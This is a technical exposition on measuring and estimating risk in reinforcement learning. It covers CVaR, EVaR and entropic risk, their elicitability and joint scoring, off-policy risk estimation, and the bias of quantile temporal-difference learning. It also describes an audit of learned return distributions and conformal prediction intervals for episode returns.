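For Gaussian returns with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the tightest bound comes from β = √(2 log(1/α))/σ and equals the EVaR, μ − σ√(2 log(1/α)). At α = 5%, this is 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, while a calibrated bound is 1.64 below. An agent trained with half this β has a bound 3.06 standard deviations below the mean, and only 0.1% of its returns are lower. If losses have a Pareto tail, E[exp(−βZ)] is infinite for every positive β, so no entropic bound exists.

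If only a few returns are possible, a small change in α can make the miss rate jump. In the running example, the risky policy's CVaR at α = 0.20 is −50, and no return is lower, so the miss rate is 0. At α = 0.21 the CVaR is −47.1, so every loss is a miss and the miss rate is 20%. In general, the miss rate of CVaR can be anywhere from 0 to just under α.

Multiplying the level by c might correct it for one policy, but the same factor may be wrong for the next, because training changes the shape of the return distribution. Banking regulators relied on a correction of this kind when they moved from VaR at 1% to CVaR at 2.5%, which give nearly the same capital requirement if losses are normal. The same difficulty arises when a regulator must choose one CVaR level for many insurers, a problem Laudagé and Sass (2025) study in *PELVE from a regulatory perspective*. When all the insurers' distributions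 came from the same family, most of the methods they compared for choosing the level gave similar answers. When they replaced some light-tailed distributions with heavy-tailed ones, the choice of method mattered a great deal.

A better objection is that VaR is also a risk measure and is calibrated. If returns are continuous, exactly a fraction α of them fall below VaR. Su gives the example of a physician who chooses a drug regimen to maximize the 0.10-quantile of a patient's improvement, which the patient should then reach with at least 90% probability. The objection is correct when the distribution is known and continuous, and the third premise then holds for CVaR, entropic risk and EVaR but not for VaR. With discrete returns, even VaR can be conservative. At α = 0.3, the risky policy's VaR is 10, but only 20% of its returns are lower. A two-sided interval also needs an upper quantile of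 the same policy, which maximizing a low quantile does not require the agent to report.

### Risk values at every level

The first premise concerns a single risk value. If someone knows a policy's CVaR at every level, they can recover its whole return distribution. By definition,

α CVaR_α(Z) = ∫₀^α q(u) du,

where q(u) is the u-quantile. Differentiating both sides with respect to α gives q(α) wherever the derivative exists. For the risky policy, α CVaR_α is −10 at α = 0.2, −5 at α = 0.7 and 25 at α = 1, with straight lines in between, starting from 0. The slopes of the three segments are −50, 10 and 100, and their widths are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. These are the possible returns and their probabilities.

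Four values are enough for a good interval. The average return between the 4% and 5% quantiles is

(0.05 × CVaR₀.₀₅ − 0.04 × CVaR₀.₀₄) / 0.01,

and for policy A this is (0.125 − 0.08)/0.01 = 4.5. The same calculation at levels 0.95 and 0.96 gives 95.5. The interval from 4.5 to 95.5 contains 91% of A's returns. For any continuous distribution, an interval built this way has between 90% and 92% coverage, because each end lies between two known quantiles.

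Entropic risk at every β also determines the distribution if the values are finite, since it gives the function E[exp(−βZ)]. For the risky policy this is

0.2e^(50β) + 0.5e^(−10β) + 0.3e^(−100β).

When β is large, the first term dominates. Its growth rate gives the lowest return, −50, and its coefficient gives the probability of that return, 0.2. After this term is subtracted, the term for the next-lowest return dominates, and repeating the process recovers every return and its probability. If returns are continuous and bounded, the derivatives at β = 0 are −E[Z], E[Z²], −E[Z³], …, and these moments determine the distribution.

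Both methods require all the values to belong to one fixed policy. An agent that optimizes separately at each level produces the best achievable value for each, but these values may come from different policies, since there may be no single policy that is optimal at every level (Godbout and Durand).

In the running example, the safe policy has the highest CVaR up to α = 7/9 and the risky policy has the highest CVaR after that. With these optimal values, the slope of α CVaR_α is 0 up to α = 0.5, then 10 up to 7/9, then 100. Someone who treated the optimal values as one policy's CVaR curve would conclude that the return is 0 with probability 0.5, 10 with probability 0.28 and 100 with probability 0.22. No policy has this distribution, because every policy that can return 100 can also return −50.

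Laudagé and Sass prove which functions can be CVaR curves. For rewards, α CVaR_α must start at 0 and its slope must never decrease as α rises. Taking the maximum of several such curves at each α preserves these properties, so the optimal values always look like the CVaR curve of a single policy, even when they come from different policies. This mistake is easier to detect with entropic risk. The entropic risk of a single bounded return is a smooth function of β, but the curve of optimal values has a kink at β ≈ 0.0156, where the optimal policy changes.

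A legitimate way to build an interval is to fix the policy first and then compute its CVaR at several levels. This evaluates the policy's return distribution, so it works equally well for a policy trained to maximize the mean.

### Whether the dual form covers ignorance of the model

In its dual form, a coherent risk measure is the lowest expected return over a set of reweighted probabilities. If the true probabilities lie in that set, the risk value is a valid lower bound on the expected return even when the agent's model is wrong, but it is not a lower bound on the next return. In the running example at α = 0.5, the bound is −14 for the risky policy, but individual episodes still return −50.

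The same α cannot serve both purposes. At α = 0.05, a normal return falls below its CVaR 1.96% of the time if the model is right. The set of permitted models allows probabilities up to 20 times as high, so under the worst of them the return falls below that CVaR about 39% of the time. For a uniform return, this worst-case rate is 50%.

The set also stays the same size no matter how much data the model is based on. For EVaR at 5%, it contains every reweighting whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model is at most log(1/0.05), about 3.0. A set that reflects uncertainty about the model shrinks as data accumulates. If there are three possible returns and their probabilities are estimated from n independent episodes, an approximate 95% confidence set contains the distributions with a divergence of at most 3.0/n. After 1,000 episodes this limit is 0.003, while the limit for EVaR at 5% is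 still 3.0.

A designer could make the set shrink by raising α as data accumulate. A limit of 0.003 corresponds to EVaR at α = 0.997, which for the risky policy is about 21, close to the mean of 25. With enough data, EVaR converges to the mean. The result is a lower confidence limit for the expected return, and like any confidence interval for a mean, it does not give a range for the return of a single episode.

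The set can also be too small. Godbout and Durand note that the reweighting multiplies existing probabilities, so it affects only events with nonzero probability. If a robot's model gives sensor failure zero probability, CVaR does not account for it at any level.

### Checking a risk value against outcomes

A forecaster who states a risk value should eventually have to compare it with actual returns. The usual method is a scoring function S(x, y), which gives the penalty for forecasting x when the outcome is y. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that a score that does not match the quantity being forecast can rank a constant guess above the correct forecast. In a simulation of 100,000 daily asset prices, a statistician who knew the process always forecast the true conditional mean, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist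 had a slightly lower average absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 compared with 0.97, and the optimist had the lowest relative error. The statistician scored best only under squared error, which matches the mean.

A property of a distribution, such as its mean or a quantile, is elicitable if some scoring function has its lowest expected penalty at the correct value and nowhere else. Squared error does this for the mean. For the α-quantile, a suitable score is

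S(v, y) = (1{y ≤ v} − α)(v − y),

where 1{y ≤ v} is 1 if y ≤ v and 0 otherwise. Raising v slightly changes the expected score at the rate P(Z ≤ v) − α, so the minimum is at the quantile. VaR is therefore elicitable whenever the quantile is unique.

Entropic risk is elicitable too. The quantity E[exp(−βZ)] is a mean, so squared error works for it. Gneiting credits Kent Osband with the principle that a one-to-one transformation of an elicitable quantity is also elicitable. Entropic risk is such a transformation, and a forecast x of it can be scored with

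(e^(−βx) − e^(−βy))²,

as long as the expected score is finite.

CVaR is not elicitable, because two distributions can have the same CVaR while a mixture of them has a different one. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, the same correct forecast minimizes the expected score under both. It also minimizes the expected score under any mixture of them, which is a weighted average of the two, so the mixture must have the same value. CVaR violates this condition. At α = 0.5, a certain return of 0 has a CVaR of 0, and so does a return of −10 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.75. In an equal mixture of the two, the worst half consists of −10 with probability 0.125 and 0 with probability 0.375, so the CVaR is −2.5. No score can therefore be right for all three distributions. Gneiting used a similar pair to prove that CVaR is not elicitable, and concluded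 that it was unclear how to compare CVaR forecasts.

Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, resolved this by scoring CVaR together with VaR. One score from their family, for a VaR forecast v and a CVaR forecast c, is

S(v, c, y) = e^c { c − v + (1/α)(v − y)₊ − 1 }.

To see why the score works, write h(v) = v − (1/α)E[(v − Z)₊], the expression in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. The expected score is then e^c(c − h(v) − 1). For any c, the v that minimizes the expected score is the one that maximizes h, which is VaR, and the maximum of h is CVaR. At that v, the derivative with respect to c is e^c(c − CVaR), so the best c is CVaR. The two measures behave differently because VaR is the point that maximizes an expectation, so it can be scored directly from outcomes, whereas CVaR is the maximum value of that expectation.

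The score cannot measure the accuracy of a CVaR forecast separately from the VaR forecast. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that only joint estimates of VaR and CVaR can be compared. For the risky policy at α = 0.5, the correct VaR is 10 and the correct CVaR is −14. Suppose one forecaster states a VaR of 10 and a CVaR of −20, and another states a VaR of 0 and a CVaR of −14. With returns measured in tens to keep the exponential moderate, their expected scores are −0.22 and −0.10. The first forecaster has the lower penalty, although only the second has the correct CVaR. If both state the correct VaR and only one states the correct CVaR, that forecaster always has the better expected score.

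Other risk measures have the same problem as CVaR. Fissler and Ziegel cite results that the mean is the only spectral measure that can be scored alone, and that a convex risk measure can be scored alone only if it is a shortfall risk measure. A shortfall risk measure is the largest amount that one can subtract from the return while keeping an expected penalty on losses below a limit. Entropic risk is a shortfall risk measure with an exponential penalty. A joint score for a weighted average of CVaRs at several levels requires a quantile for each level below 1.

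These scores are also useful in training. Zhang and Godin train one neural network to estimate VaR and another to estimate the gap between VaR and CVaR, using a joint score for both, which avoids simulating many continuations from every state. In their hedging experiments, scores highly sensitive to the tail gave the most accurate risk estimates when there were enough extreme outcomes to learn from. When such outcomes were very rare, scores whose gradients level off could be more stable. Training was unstable or diverged unless they shifted the value estimates into a range where the score was more strongly curved.

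A good score shows that a forecast of a risk value is accurate, not that an interval has the right coverage. Coverage is simpler to check. If a 95% lower bound is calibrated, the returns of about 50 in 1,000 independent episodes should fall below it, and a count of 12 would be strong evidence of miscalibration. But about 12 returns would be expected to fall below an exactly correct CVaR at the 5% level if losses have a Pareto tail of index 2.

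## Risk values and return distributions estimated from data

Engineers rarely know a policy's return distribution, so they have to estimate risk values from recorded episodes. The estimation errors are larger for tail measures than for the mean, because most episodes contain little information about the tail.

### How little data a tail contains

With 200 episodes, the estimated CVaR at α = 0.05 is the average of the ten lowest returns. If returns are normal with standard deviation σ, this estimate has a standard error of about 2.47σ/√n after n episodes, compared with σ/√n for the mean. Estimating CVaR as accurately as the mean therefore takes about six times as many episodes. Rare disasters may not appear in the data. If a policy crashes once in 1,000 episodes on average, about 82% of datasets of 200 episodes contain no crash.

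Without assuming normality, one can still put a band around the whole distribution. Write F(t) for the probability that the return is at most t, and F̂(t) for the share of n observed returns that are at most t. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality holds for every distribution:

P( sup over t of |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With 1,000 episodes, the right-hand side is 0.05 at ε ≈ 0.043, so with 95% confidence, F is within 0.043 of F̂ everywhere. At the true 5% quantile of a continuous return, F is 0.05, so F̂ is between about 0.007 and 0.093. The quantile then lies between the 8th-lowest and the 93rd-lowest returns. For normal returns, that range is roughly 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. With 200 episodes, ε is 0.096, which is more than 0.05, so the band puts no lower limit on the 5% quantile.

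The band is this wide partly because it covers every level at once. The number of returns below the 5% quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 6.9, which places that quantile, taken alone, between about the 37th-lowest and the 64th-lowest return.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) gives two kinds of confidence limits for CVaR. The first, published by Brown in 2007, depends only on the sample size, the level and the range of possible returns. Suppose policy A has returns uniform between 0 and 100, so its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 2.5. With 1,000 episodes, Brown's 95% limits are 64 below the estimate and 77 above it, too wide to be useful for returns in this range.

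The second kind, from Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), also uses the observed returns. The lower limit is the CVaR after moving a share √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) of the probability to the lowest possible return, where n is the number of episodes and δ is the allowed chance of error. With 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, that share is 3.9%, so observed returns make up only 1.1 percentage points of the worst 5%. The upper limit is the CVaR after removing the lowest 3.9% of returns instead. In a typical sample from policy A, the lower limit is about 0.1 and the upper limit is about 6.4.

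The lower limit depends heavily on the worst return the engineer considers possible. If a crash could return −1,000, the limit falls to about −774, even if none of the 1,000 episodes included a crash. Without a known lowest return, there is no finite lower limit, because even a very unlikely return can lower CVaR by any amount if it is bad enough.

### Reusing data from another policy

Often the available episodes come from a different policy. A hospital that is considering a new treatment policy, for example, has records only of the old one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits*, studied this problem for episodes with a single decision. They give each episode a weight w, the probability of its action under the target policy divided by the probability under the behavior policy. The estimated distribution is then

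F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ 1{zᵢ ≤ t},

where zᵢ is the return of episode i.

Suppose the behavior policy in the running example picks each action in state 1 with probability 0.5, and the target is the risky policy. Episodes with the risky action have weight 2, those with the safe action have weight 0, and those that start in state 2 have weight 1. Out of 1,000 episodes, we expect about 100 losses of 50, 150 returns of 100 from the risky action and 500 returns of 10 from state 2. After weighting, their shares are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are the correct probabilities under the risky policy.

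With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate, with values above 1 cut to 1, is everywhere within

4w_max log(4/δ)/n + 2√(2w₂ log(4/δ)/n)

of the true distribution. Here w_max is the largest weight and w₂ is the average squared weight under the behavior policy. In the example w_max is 2 and w₂ is 1.5, so the half-width for 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence is 0.26, six times that of the DKW band.

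The band also gives limits on risk measures. If returns span a range of length D and the estimated distribution is off by at most ε, then the mean is off by at most Dε, CVaR by at most Dε/α and the variance by at most 3D²ε. For entropic risk, a similar argument multiplies ε by (e^(βD) − 1)/β, which grows exponentially with β. All these limits come from the same band, so they hold together with 95% confidence however many measures the hospital examines. The band also limits VaR, but the error in VaR has no bound proportional to ε because VaR can jump across a gap between possible returns.

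In the example, D is 150, so the guaranteed interval for CVaR at α = 0.5 is the estimate plus or minus 79. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 would take about 190,000 episodes. The guarantee is very conservative here, since the actual standard error with 1,000 episodes is only about 2.3.

Estimation is much harder for longer episodes. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) multiply the weights of all the steps in an episode. If the target policy always takes one particular action in each state, a single different action reduces the weight of the whole episode to 0. Even if the behavior policy chooses the same action 95% of the time, only about one in 28,500 episodes of 200 steps matches throughout. Apart from a term that shrinks faster, the error is proportional to √(E[w²]/n), where w is now the weight of the whole episode. Huang and colleagues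 prove that for large n no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor. For CVaR, the worst-case error also contains D/α, so estimating rarer tails unavoidably takes more data.

A model of the environment can help in less extreme cases. The doubly robust method starts from the return distribution that the model predicts and uses the weighted data only to correct it. Huang and colleagues tested it on a grid with a cliff and on a diabetes simulator, both with 200-step episodes. It was more accurate than weighting alone for the mean, CVaR and the average of the best outcomes, although the model alone was sometimes better when there were very few episodes. In the earlier single-decision experiments, it needed about a tenth as much data as weighting on one dataset. On another, it did worse than weighting until there was enough data to fit a good model.

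Off-policy risk assessment gives a confidence interval for a risk value. With unlimited data from the running example, the interval for CVaR at α = 0.5 shrinks to −14, a return that no episode produces. The underlying band bounds every quantile, so it contains information about single episodes, but the interval for the risk value omits this information.

### Picking the policy with the best estimate

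The usual CVaR estimate is too high on average, even for one policy chosen in advance. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, CVaR is the maximum, over thresholds z, of an expectation. The estimate replaces that expectation with a sample average, so the maximizing threshold can fit chance variation in the sample. For the risky policy at α = 0.5, the estimate from two episodes is the lower of the two returns, which averages −3.5, while the true CVaR is −14. This bias shrinks as the sample grows.

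Choosing the policy with the highest estimated CVaR adds a second bias, because an estimate can be highest due to a lucky sample. Suppose an engineer tests 20 policies for 200 episodes each, and all have normal returns with a standard deviation of 10 and the same true CVaR. At α = 0.05, each estimate has a standard error of about 1.7. The highest of 20 independent estimates is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the chosen policy's CVaR is overestimated by about 3.3.

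Confidence limits have the same problem. If each policy has a lower limit that is correct 95% of the time, the limit for the winning policy is too high in 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, of such experiments. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for many risk measures does not prevent this, because it applies to one policy fixed in advance.

The engineer can remove the selection bias by running new episodes of the chosen policy and using only those for the final estimate. Alternatively, the engineer can divide the allowed error probability by 20 so that all 20 bands hold at once. With 1,000 episodes per policy, this increases the DKW half-width only from 0.043 to 0.058. But a training algorithm may compare thousands of policies without keeping a list, in which case new episodes are safer.

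### Quantile temporal-difference learning

All the estimates so far use complete returns. Distributional reinforcement learning can instead learn from single steps, using its own estimate for the next state in place of the rest of the episode. A common algorithm of this type is quantile temporal-difference learning, which engineers have used to steer stratospheric balloons, among other things. It stores m numbers θ₁(s), …, θ_m(s) for each state s. They estimate the quantiles at the levels τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), which for m = 2 are 0.25 and 0.75. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm does the following:

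1. It computes m possible returns, r + γθⱼ(s′) for j = 1, …, m.
2. For each i, it finds the share of these returns that are below θᵢ(s).
3. It adds η(τᵢ − share) to θᵢ(s), where η is a small step size.

Suppose the estimates for s are 0 and 20, those for s′ are 5 and 30, the reward is 1 and there is no discounting. Adding the reward to the estimates for s′ gives possible returns of 6 and 31. Neither is below 0, so the lower estimate rises by 0.25η. One of the two is below 20, so the upper estimate rises by (0.75 − 0.5)η = 0.25η. An estimate stops drifting when, on average, the share of possible returns below it equals its level, which is the definition of a quantile. No update can exceed η, however extreme the reward.

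*An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2023) proves that the estimates converge with probability 1 if the step sizes decrease suitably, even if rewards have infinite variance. They converge to a fixed point, or one of a set of fixed points, at which each estimate is a quantile of the possible returns computed from the other estimates. This limit generally differs from the true return distribution, because the algorithm reduces each state's distribution to m numbers and uses those to estimate the distributions for earlier states.

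A small example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a state pays 1 at every step, the episode continues with probability 0.6 after each step, and γ is 0.9. The true return is 1 with probability 0.4, 1.9 with probability 0.24, 2.71 with probability 0.144, and so on. Longer episodes have returns closer to 10 but never reach it. With m = 2, the algorithm works with three possible returns:

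| Possible return | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (the episode ends) | 0.4 |
| 1 + 0.9θ₁ | 0.3 |
| 1 + 0.9θ₂ | 0.3 |

The 25% quantile is 1, so θ₁ = 1. The largest possible return has probability 30%, so it is also the 75% quantile. This means θ₂ = 1 + 0.9θ₂, so θ₂ = 10, which is the return of an episode that never ends. The true 75% quantile is 2.71.

Rowland and colleagues found the same effect in a two-state example where the return is always below 20. With two quantiles, the algorithm gives the value 20 a probability of one half. With 100 quantiles, the learned distribution is very close to the true one, but the highest estimate is still 20. They also prove that if every reward lies between R_min and R_max, the learned quantiles differ from the true ones by at most

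(R_max − R_min)/(2m(1 − γ)²)

on average over all levels. If rewards in the continuing example can range from 0 to 1, this is 50/m, or 0.5 for 100 quantiles. A small average error does not guarantee that the extreme quantiles are accurate, and these are the ones that form the ends of a prediction interval. With ten quantiles, the estimate for the 95% level is still 10, although the true quantile is 4.7.

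### Sampling error and confidence intervals for learned quantiles

*The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (2023) separates the error in estimating the mean into two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as more is collected. The second is the distance between the fixed point and the truth, which more data cannot reduce. In 2026, researchers published several results on the error from limited data, all for problems with finitely many states and actions and smoothly distributed rewards.

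*A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the first convergence rates for the algorithm itself when a simulator updates every state in each round. The paper measures error as distance from the algorithm's fixed point. After T rounds with suitably decreasing step sizes, the largest error in any quantile is about √(m/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. With a constant step size η, the effect of the starting values fades quickly, but the estimates keep fluctuating by an amount proportional to √η.

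Another approach is to estimate a model of the environment from n samples of each state–action pair and solve for that model's fixed point. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar rate of √(m/n) for this estimate and separately bound the distance from the fixed point to the true distribution. They also derive confidence intervals for averages of smooth functions under the learned distribution. The intervals rely on a normal approximation whose error bound grows as m^(13/4) and falls only as n^(−1/4), so the guarantee may require very large samples.

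*Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) shows that a finer set of quantiles is harder to estimate, as the factor √m suggests, only for some reward distributions and some measures of error. If the probability density of the rewards stays above some positive minimum over their whole range, the error is proportional to 1/√n for any number of quantiles. If the density falls to zero at both ends of the range, this still holds for the root-mean-square error over all quantiles. Measures that give more weight to the largest errors grow with m in some problems, whatever the estimation method. When the density is low near an extreme quantile, few observations fall there, and the resulting error has little effect on an average over all quantiles.

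*Online Inference for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gives two kinds of confidence intervals for learned quantiles. The first applies at a sample size fixed in advance. It is centered on the average of all the estimates made during training, and its width depends on how much that running average moved. Its coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows.

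The second kind remains valid if someone checks the results repeatedly and stops whenever they like. For each candidate set of quantiles, the method tracks the total profit from a series of bets that the candidate is wrong. Bets against the true fixed point make no profit on average, so a large profit is unlikely, and the method discards any candidate whose bets have made a large profit. With probability at least 1 − α, where α is now the allowed chance of error, the interval contains the fixed point at all times. Its width shrinks as √(log log T/T), slightly slower than 1/√T, and no method with the same guarantee can generally achieve a faster rate.

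Both kinds of interval cover the fixed point for the chosen number of quantiles. If the rewards in the continuing example had a little smooth noise, as the theorems require, a 95% interval for the upper of two quantiles would shrink to a number near 10. That interval would be correct for the fixed point, but it would exclude both the true 75% quantile and the return of nearly every episode. Using more quantiles brings the fixed point closer to the true distribution, but the result is still a confidence interval for a quantile and does not give a range for the next return.

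### An audit of trained agents

Most applications use neural networks, to which these theorems do not apply. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?*, Prasad (2026) compared the return distributions that networks learned with the returns that agents got. The comparison covered 33 training runs on three small games from the MinAtar collection (Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix). Fifteen runs used QR-DQN, the neural-network version of quantile temporal-difference learning. Nine used C51, which learns probabilities for a fixed list of returns, and nine used IQN, which can estimate the quantile at any level.

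Prasad looked for states where a risk-averse agent might choose differently from one that maximizes the mean. This requires a trade-off, meaning that each of the two actions with the highest estimated means is better than the other at some quantiles. The size of the trade-off is the average distance between the two actions' quantiles minus the difference between their means. In state 1 of the running example, the average distance between the risky and safe actions is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 80 and the means differ by 40, so the trade-off is 40. The trade-off would be 0 if one action were better at every quantile.

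For each run, Prasad collected 2,000 states, ranked them by the size of the predicted trade-off and audited 49 from different parts of the ranking. To audit a state, Prasad restarted the game from it 2,000 times for each of the two actions, then let the agent play on with its usual policy. Prasad counted a predicted trade-off as refuted if it was larger than the measured returns could plausibly support, at 95% confidence. It counted as confirmed if the measured difference was larger than the difference that chance produces between two sets of restarts with the same action.

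The table shows how many of the predicted trade-offs in the top 2% of the ranking were refuted.

| Algorithm | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

None of the 1,617 audited states had a confirmed trade-off, and the predicted trade-offs were almost uncorrelated with the measured ones. In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states for QR-DQN, the agent had already lost the ball and all 2,000 restarts gave the same return, but the network still predicted different risks for the two actions.

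The refutation rate fell to between 5% and 20% further down the ranking, but this does not show that the smaller predictions were accurate, because the test can't refute a very small trade-off. To check for this effect, Prasad randomly shuffled each QR-DQN run's predictions among its audited states. The refutation rate at the top of the ranking was then 81%, compared with 79% for the real predictions, so the networks assigned their largest predicted trade-offs to states no more accurately than chance.

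Errors are concentrated among the top-ranked states because ranking thousands of states by predicted trade-off selects the largest errors, just as choosing the best of 20 policies selects the luckiest sample. Prasad compared networks trained on the same game from different random starting points. When one network ranked a trade-off near the top, the others typically predicted one only about 4% as large. Longer training did not lower the refutation rate in Breakout, which was 81% after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4.

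An audit that confirms nothing might be faulty, as two early versions were. The first copied the game's random-number generator at every restart, so each restart replayed the same future and there seemed to be no real risk. The second used only 200 restarts and a fixed threshold, and because of noise it appeared to confirm two-thirds of the trade-offs.

Prasad therefore tested the final version on a game with known risks. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble with the same mean, and the screen shows the size of the gamble. The audit confirmed 97% of the trade-offs in all audited states, missing only those where the gamble had size 0. In a version with much smaller gambles, it confirmed 96% to 100% of the real trade-offs. The correlation between predicted and true trade-offs was about 0.9 in both versions. So the audit can detect real risk, and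 QR-DQN can learn risk that is this simple and visible.

### Acting on the estimates and trying to repair them

False trade-offs do not necessarily lead to bad decisions. An action can have a lower CVaR than another because it is worse at every quantile, and a network may predict this correctly. Prasad took the top-ranked states where the two actions had clearly different measured CVaRs at α = 0.1 and checked how often each rule chose the safer action.

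| Algorithm and rule | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, highest estimated CVaR | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| QR-DQN, highest estimated mean | 44% | 63% | 48% |
| C51, highest estimated CVaR | 65% | 28% | 36% |
| C51, highest estimated mean | 71% | 56% | 57% |

With QR-DQN, following the estimated CVaR did much better than ignoring risk in Breakout, but worse than chance in Seaquest and about as well as chance in Asterix. With IQN, it also did well in Breakout, at 79% compared with 42% for the mean, but was at chance in Seaquest and did worse than the mean in Asterix. Each QR-DQN and C51 figure is based on only 14 to 35 states, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Prasad found no way to tell in advance when following the estimated CVaR would work well.

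Three attempted repairs did not solve the problem:

- **Training for CVaR.** A QR-DQN agent trained to choose actions by their estimated CVaR still had 88% to 98% of its top predictions refuted and none confirmed.
- **Averaging five networks.** This lowered the refutation rate from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but only from 100% to 98% in Seaquest. It produced eight confirmed trade-offs, all in Breakout.
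- **Rescaling the predictions.** Prasad fitted the best increasing function from predicted to measured trade-offs on some states and applied it to others. In the games with known risks, this removed all refutations and kept nearly all the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, it lowered the refutation rate only by shrinking the largest predictions to 12–22% of their size, and it identified no real trade-offs.

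The last result suggests that the MinAtar networks had no usable information about these risk differences, since rescaling can correct a biased prediction but not an uninformative one. The same type of network could fit the true distributions when trained on them directly. Prasad therefore attributes the errors to the training process, in which the network learns from its own changing estimates.

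The evidence beyond small games is limited. Prasad audited one pretrained QR-DQN agent on each of two full-size Atari games. The audit refuted all 14 top predictions in Breakout but only 2 of 14 in Seaquest, where the average predicted trade-off was slightly below the noise level. The agents had trained without the random action repeats used in the audit, so their predictions could not have reflected that source of risk. The method also requires a simulator that can restart thousands of times from the same state, which is rarely possible with a physical robot.

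MinAtar seems to contain few real trade-offs of the predicted size, so the results mostly show false alarms. How well these networks detect faint risks in a complicated game is still unknown.

The audit also does not measure the coverage of prediction intervals. It compares two actions in the same state, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. A network that made every return distribution twice as wide as it should be could pass the audit even though its intervals were badly calibrated. Prasad did not test methods that correct learned quantiles with held-out returns, such as the conformal method of Gan and colleagues.

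## How calibrated prediction intervals for returns are built

A direct way to calibrate an interval is to test predictions on held-out episodes. Split conformal prediction does this, and it works with any model of the return, even a poor one. It needs complete episodes from the policy whose returns are being predicted. Other methods can be used when only other data are available, but their guarantees require more assumptions.

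### Calibrating on held-out episodes

Suppose an engineer has fixed a policy and a model that predicts its return from the start state. The engineer runs the policy for 99 new episodes and records the error |return − prediction| for each. The 90% interval is the prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. In general, with n new episodes and a target coverage of 1 − α, the half-width is the error of rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. If that rank is above n, the interval is infinite, so a finite 90% interval requires at least 9 new episodes and a finite 95% interval at least 19.

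Coverage follows from the episodes being exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. With the next episode included there are 100 errors, and the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99 exactly when its rank is at most 90, which has probability 90/100. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, coverage is always between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) starts from this standard result.

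The argument does not require the model to be accurate. Take a policy with returns uniform between 0 and 100. If the model predicts 50, the 90th smallest error is about 45 and the interval runs from 5 to 95. If the model predicts 30, the error is about 60 and the interval runs from −30 to 90. Both intervals have 90% coverage, but the worse model gives a wider one. For the risky policy in the running example, if the model predicts 25, every error is 15 or 75. The 90% interval is almost certain to be −50 to 100, which contains every possible return.

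Absolute errors give the same width in every state. A common alternative starts from learned quantiles, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles q_lo and q_hi, and uses the error

max(q_lo − Z, Z − q_hi),

which is negative when the return lies inside the learned range. The calibrated error is then the distance by which to move both ends outward. If a network gives 20 to 80 for the uniform policy, the correction is about 15, which restores 5 to 95. This repairs ranges that are too narrow or too wide overall. But the correction is the same in every state, so it cannot supply the information about which states are risky that Prasad's audit found missing.

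The 90% is also an average over possible sets of held-out episodes. If errors are continuous, coverage varies from one set of 99 episodes to another, following a beta distribution with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses this distribution to give a lower limit on coverage that holds for most sets. With 99 episodes, coverage is at least about 85% for 95% of sets, and with 999 episodes it is at least about 88%.

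### Episodes from another policy

If the held-out episodes come from a behavior policy and the next episode will come from a different target policy, they are not exchangeable. Taufiq and colleagues correct for this in problems with a single decision. They give an episode with start state x and return z the weight

w(x, z) = P_target(z | x) / P_behavior(z | x).

Each held-out error counts in proportion to its weight. The next episode has weight w(x, z) for each candidate return z, and its error is set to infinity because its return is unknown. The interval contains every z whose error is at most the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of these errors. The only change to the proof is that, given all n + 1 episodes but not which of them is new, each one's probability of being new is proportional to its weight instead of equal to 1/(n + 1).

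If the weight of a candidate return exceeds a share α of the total, the quantile is infinite and the method cannot exclude that return. The weights also have to be known. With estimated weights ŵ, Taufiq and colleagues prove that coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X, Z) − w(X, Z)|,

where the expectation is under the behavior policy. Their estimate of w uses a model of the outcome of each action. They argue that this is safer than reading an interval directly from the same model, because the model's errors affect coverage only through the weights.

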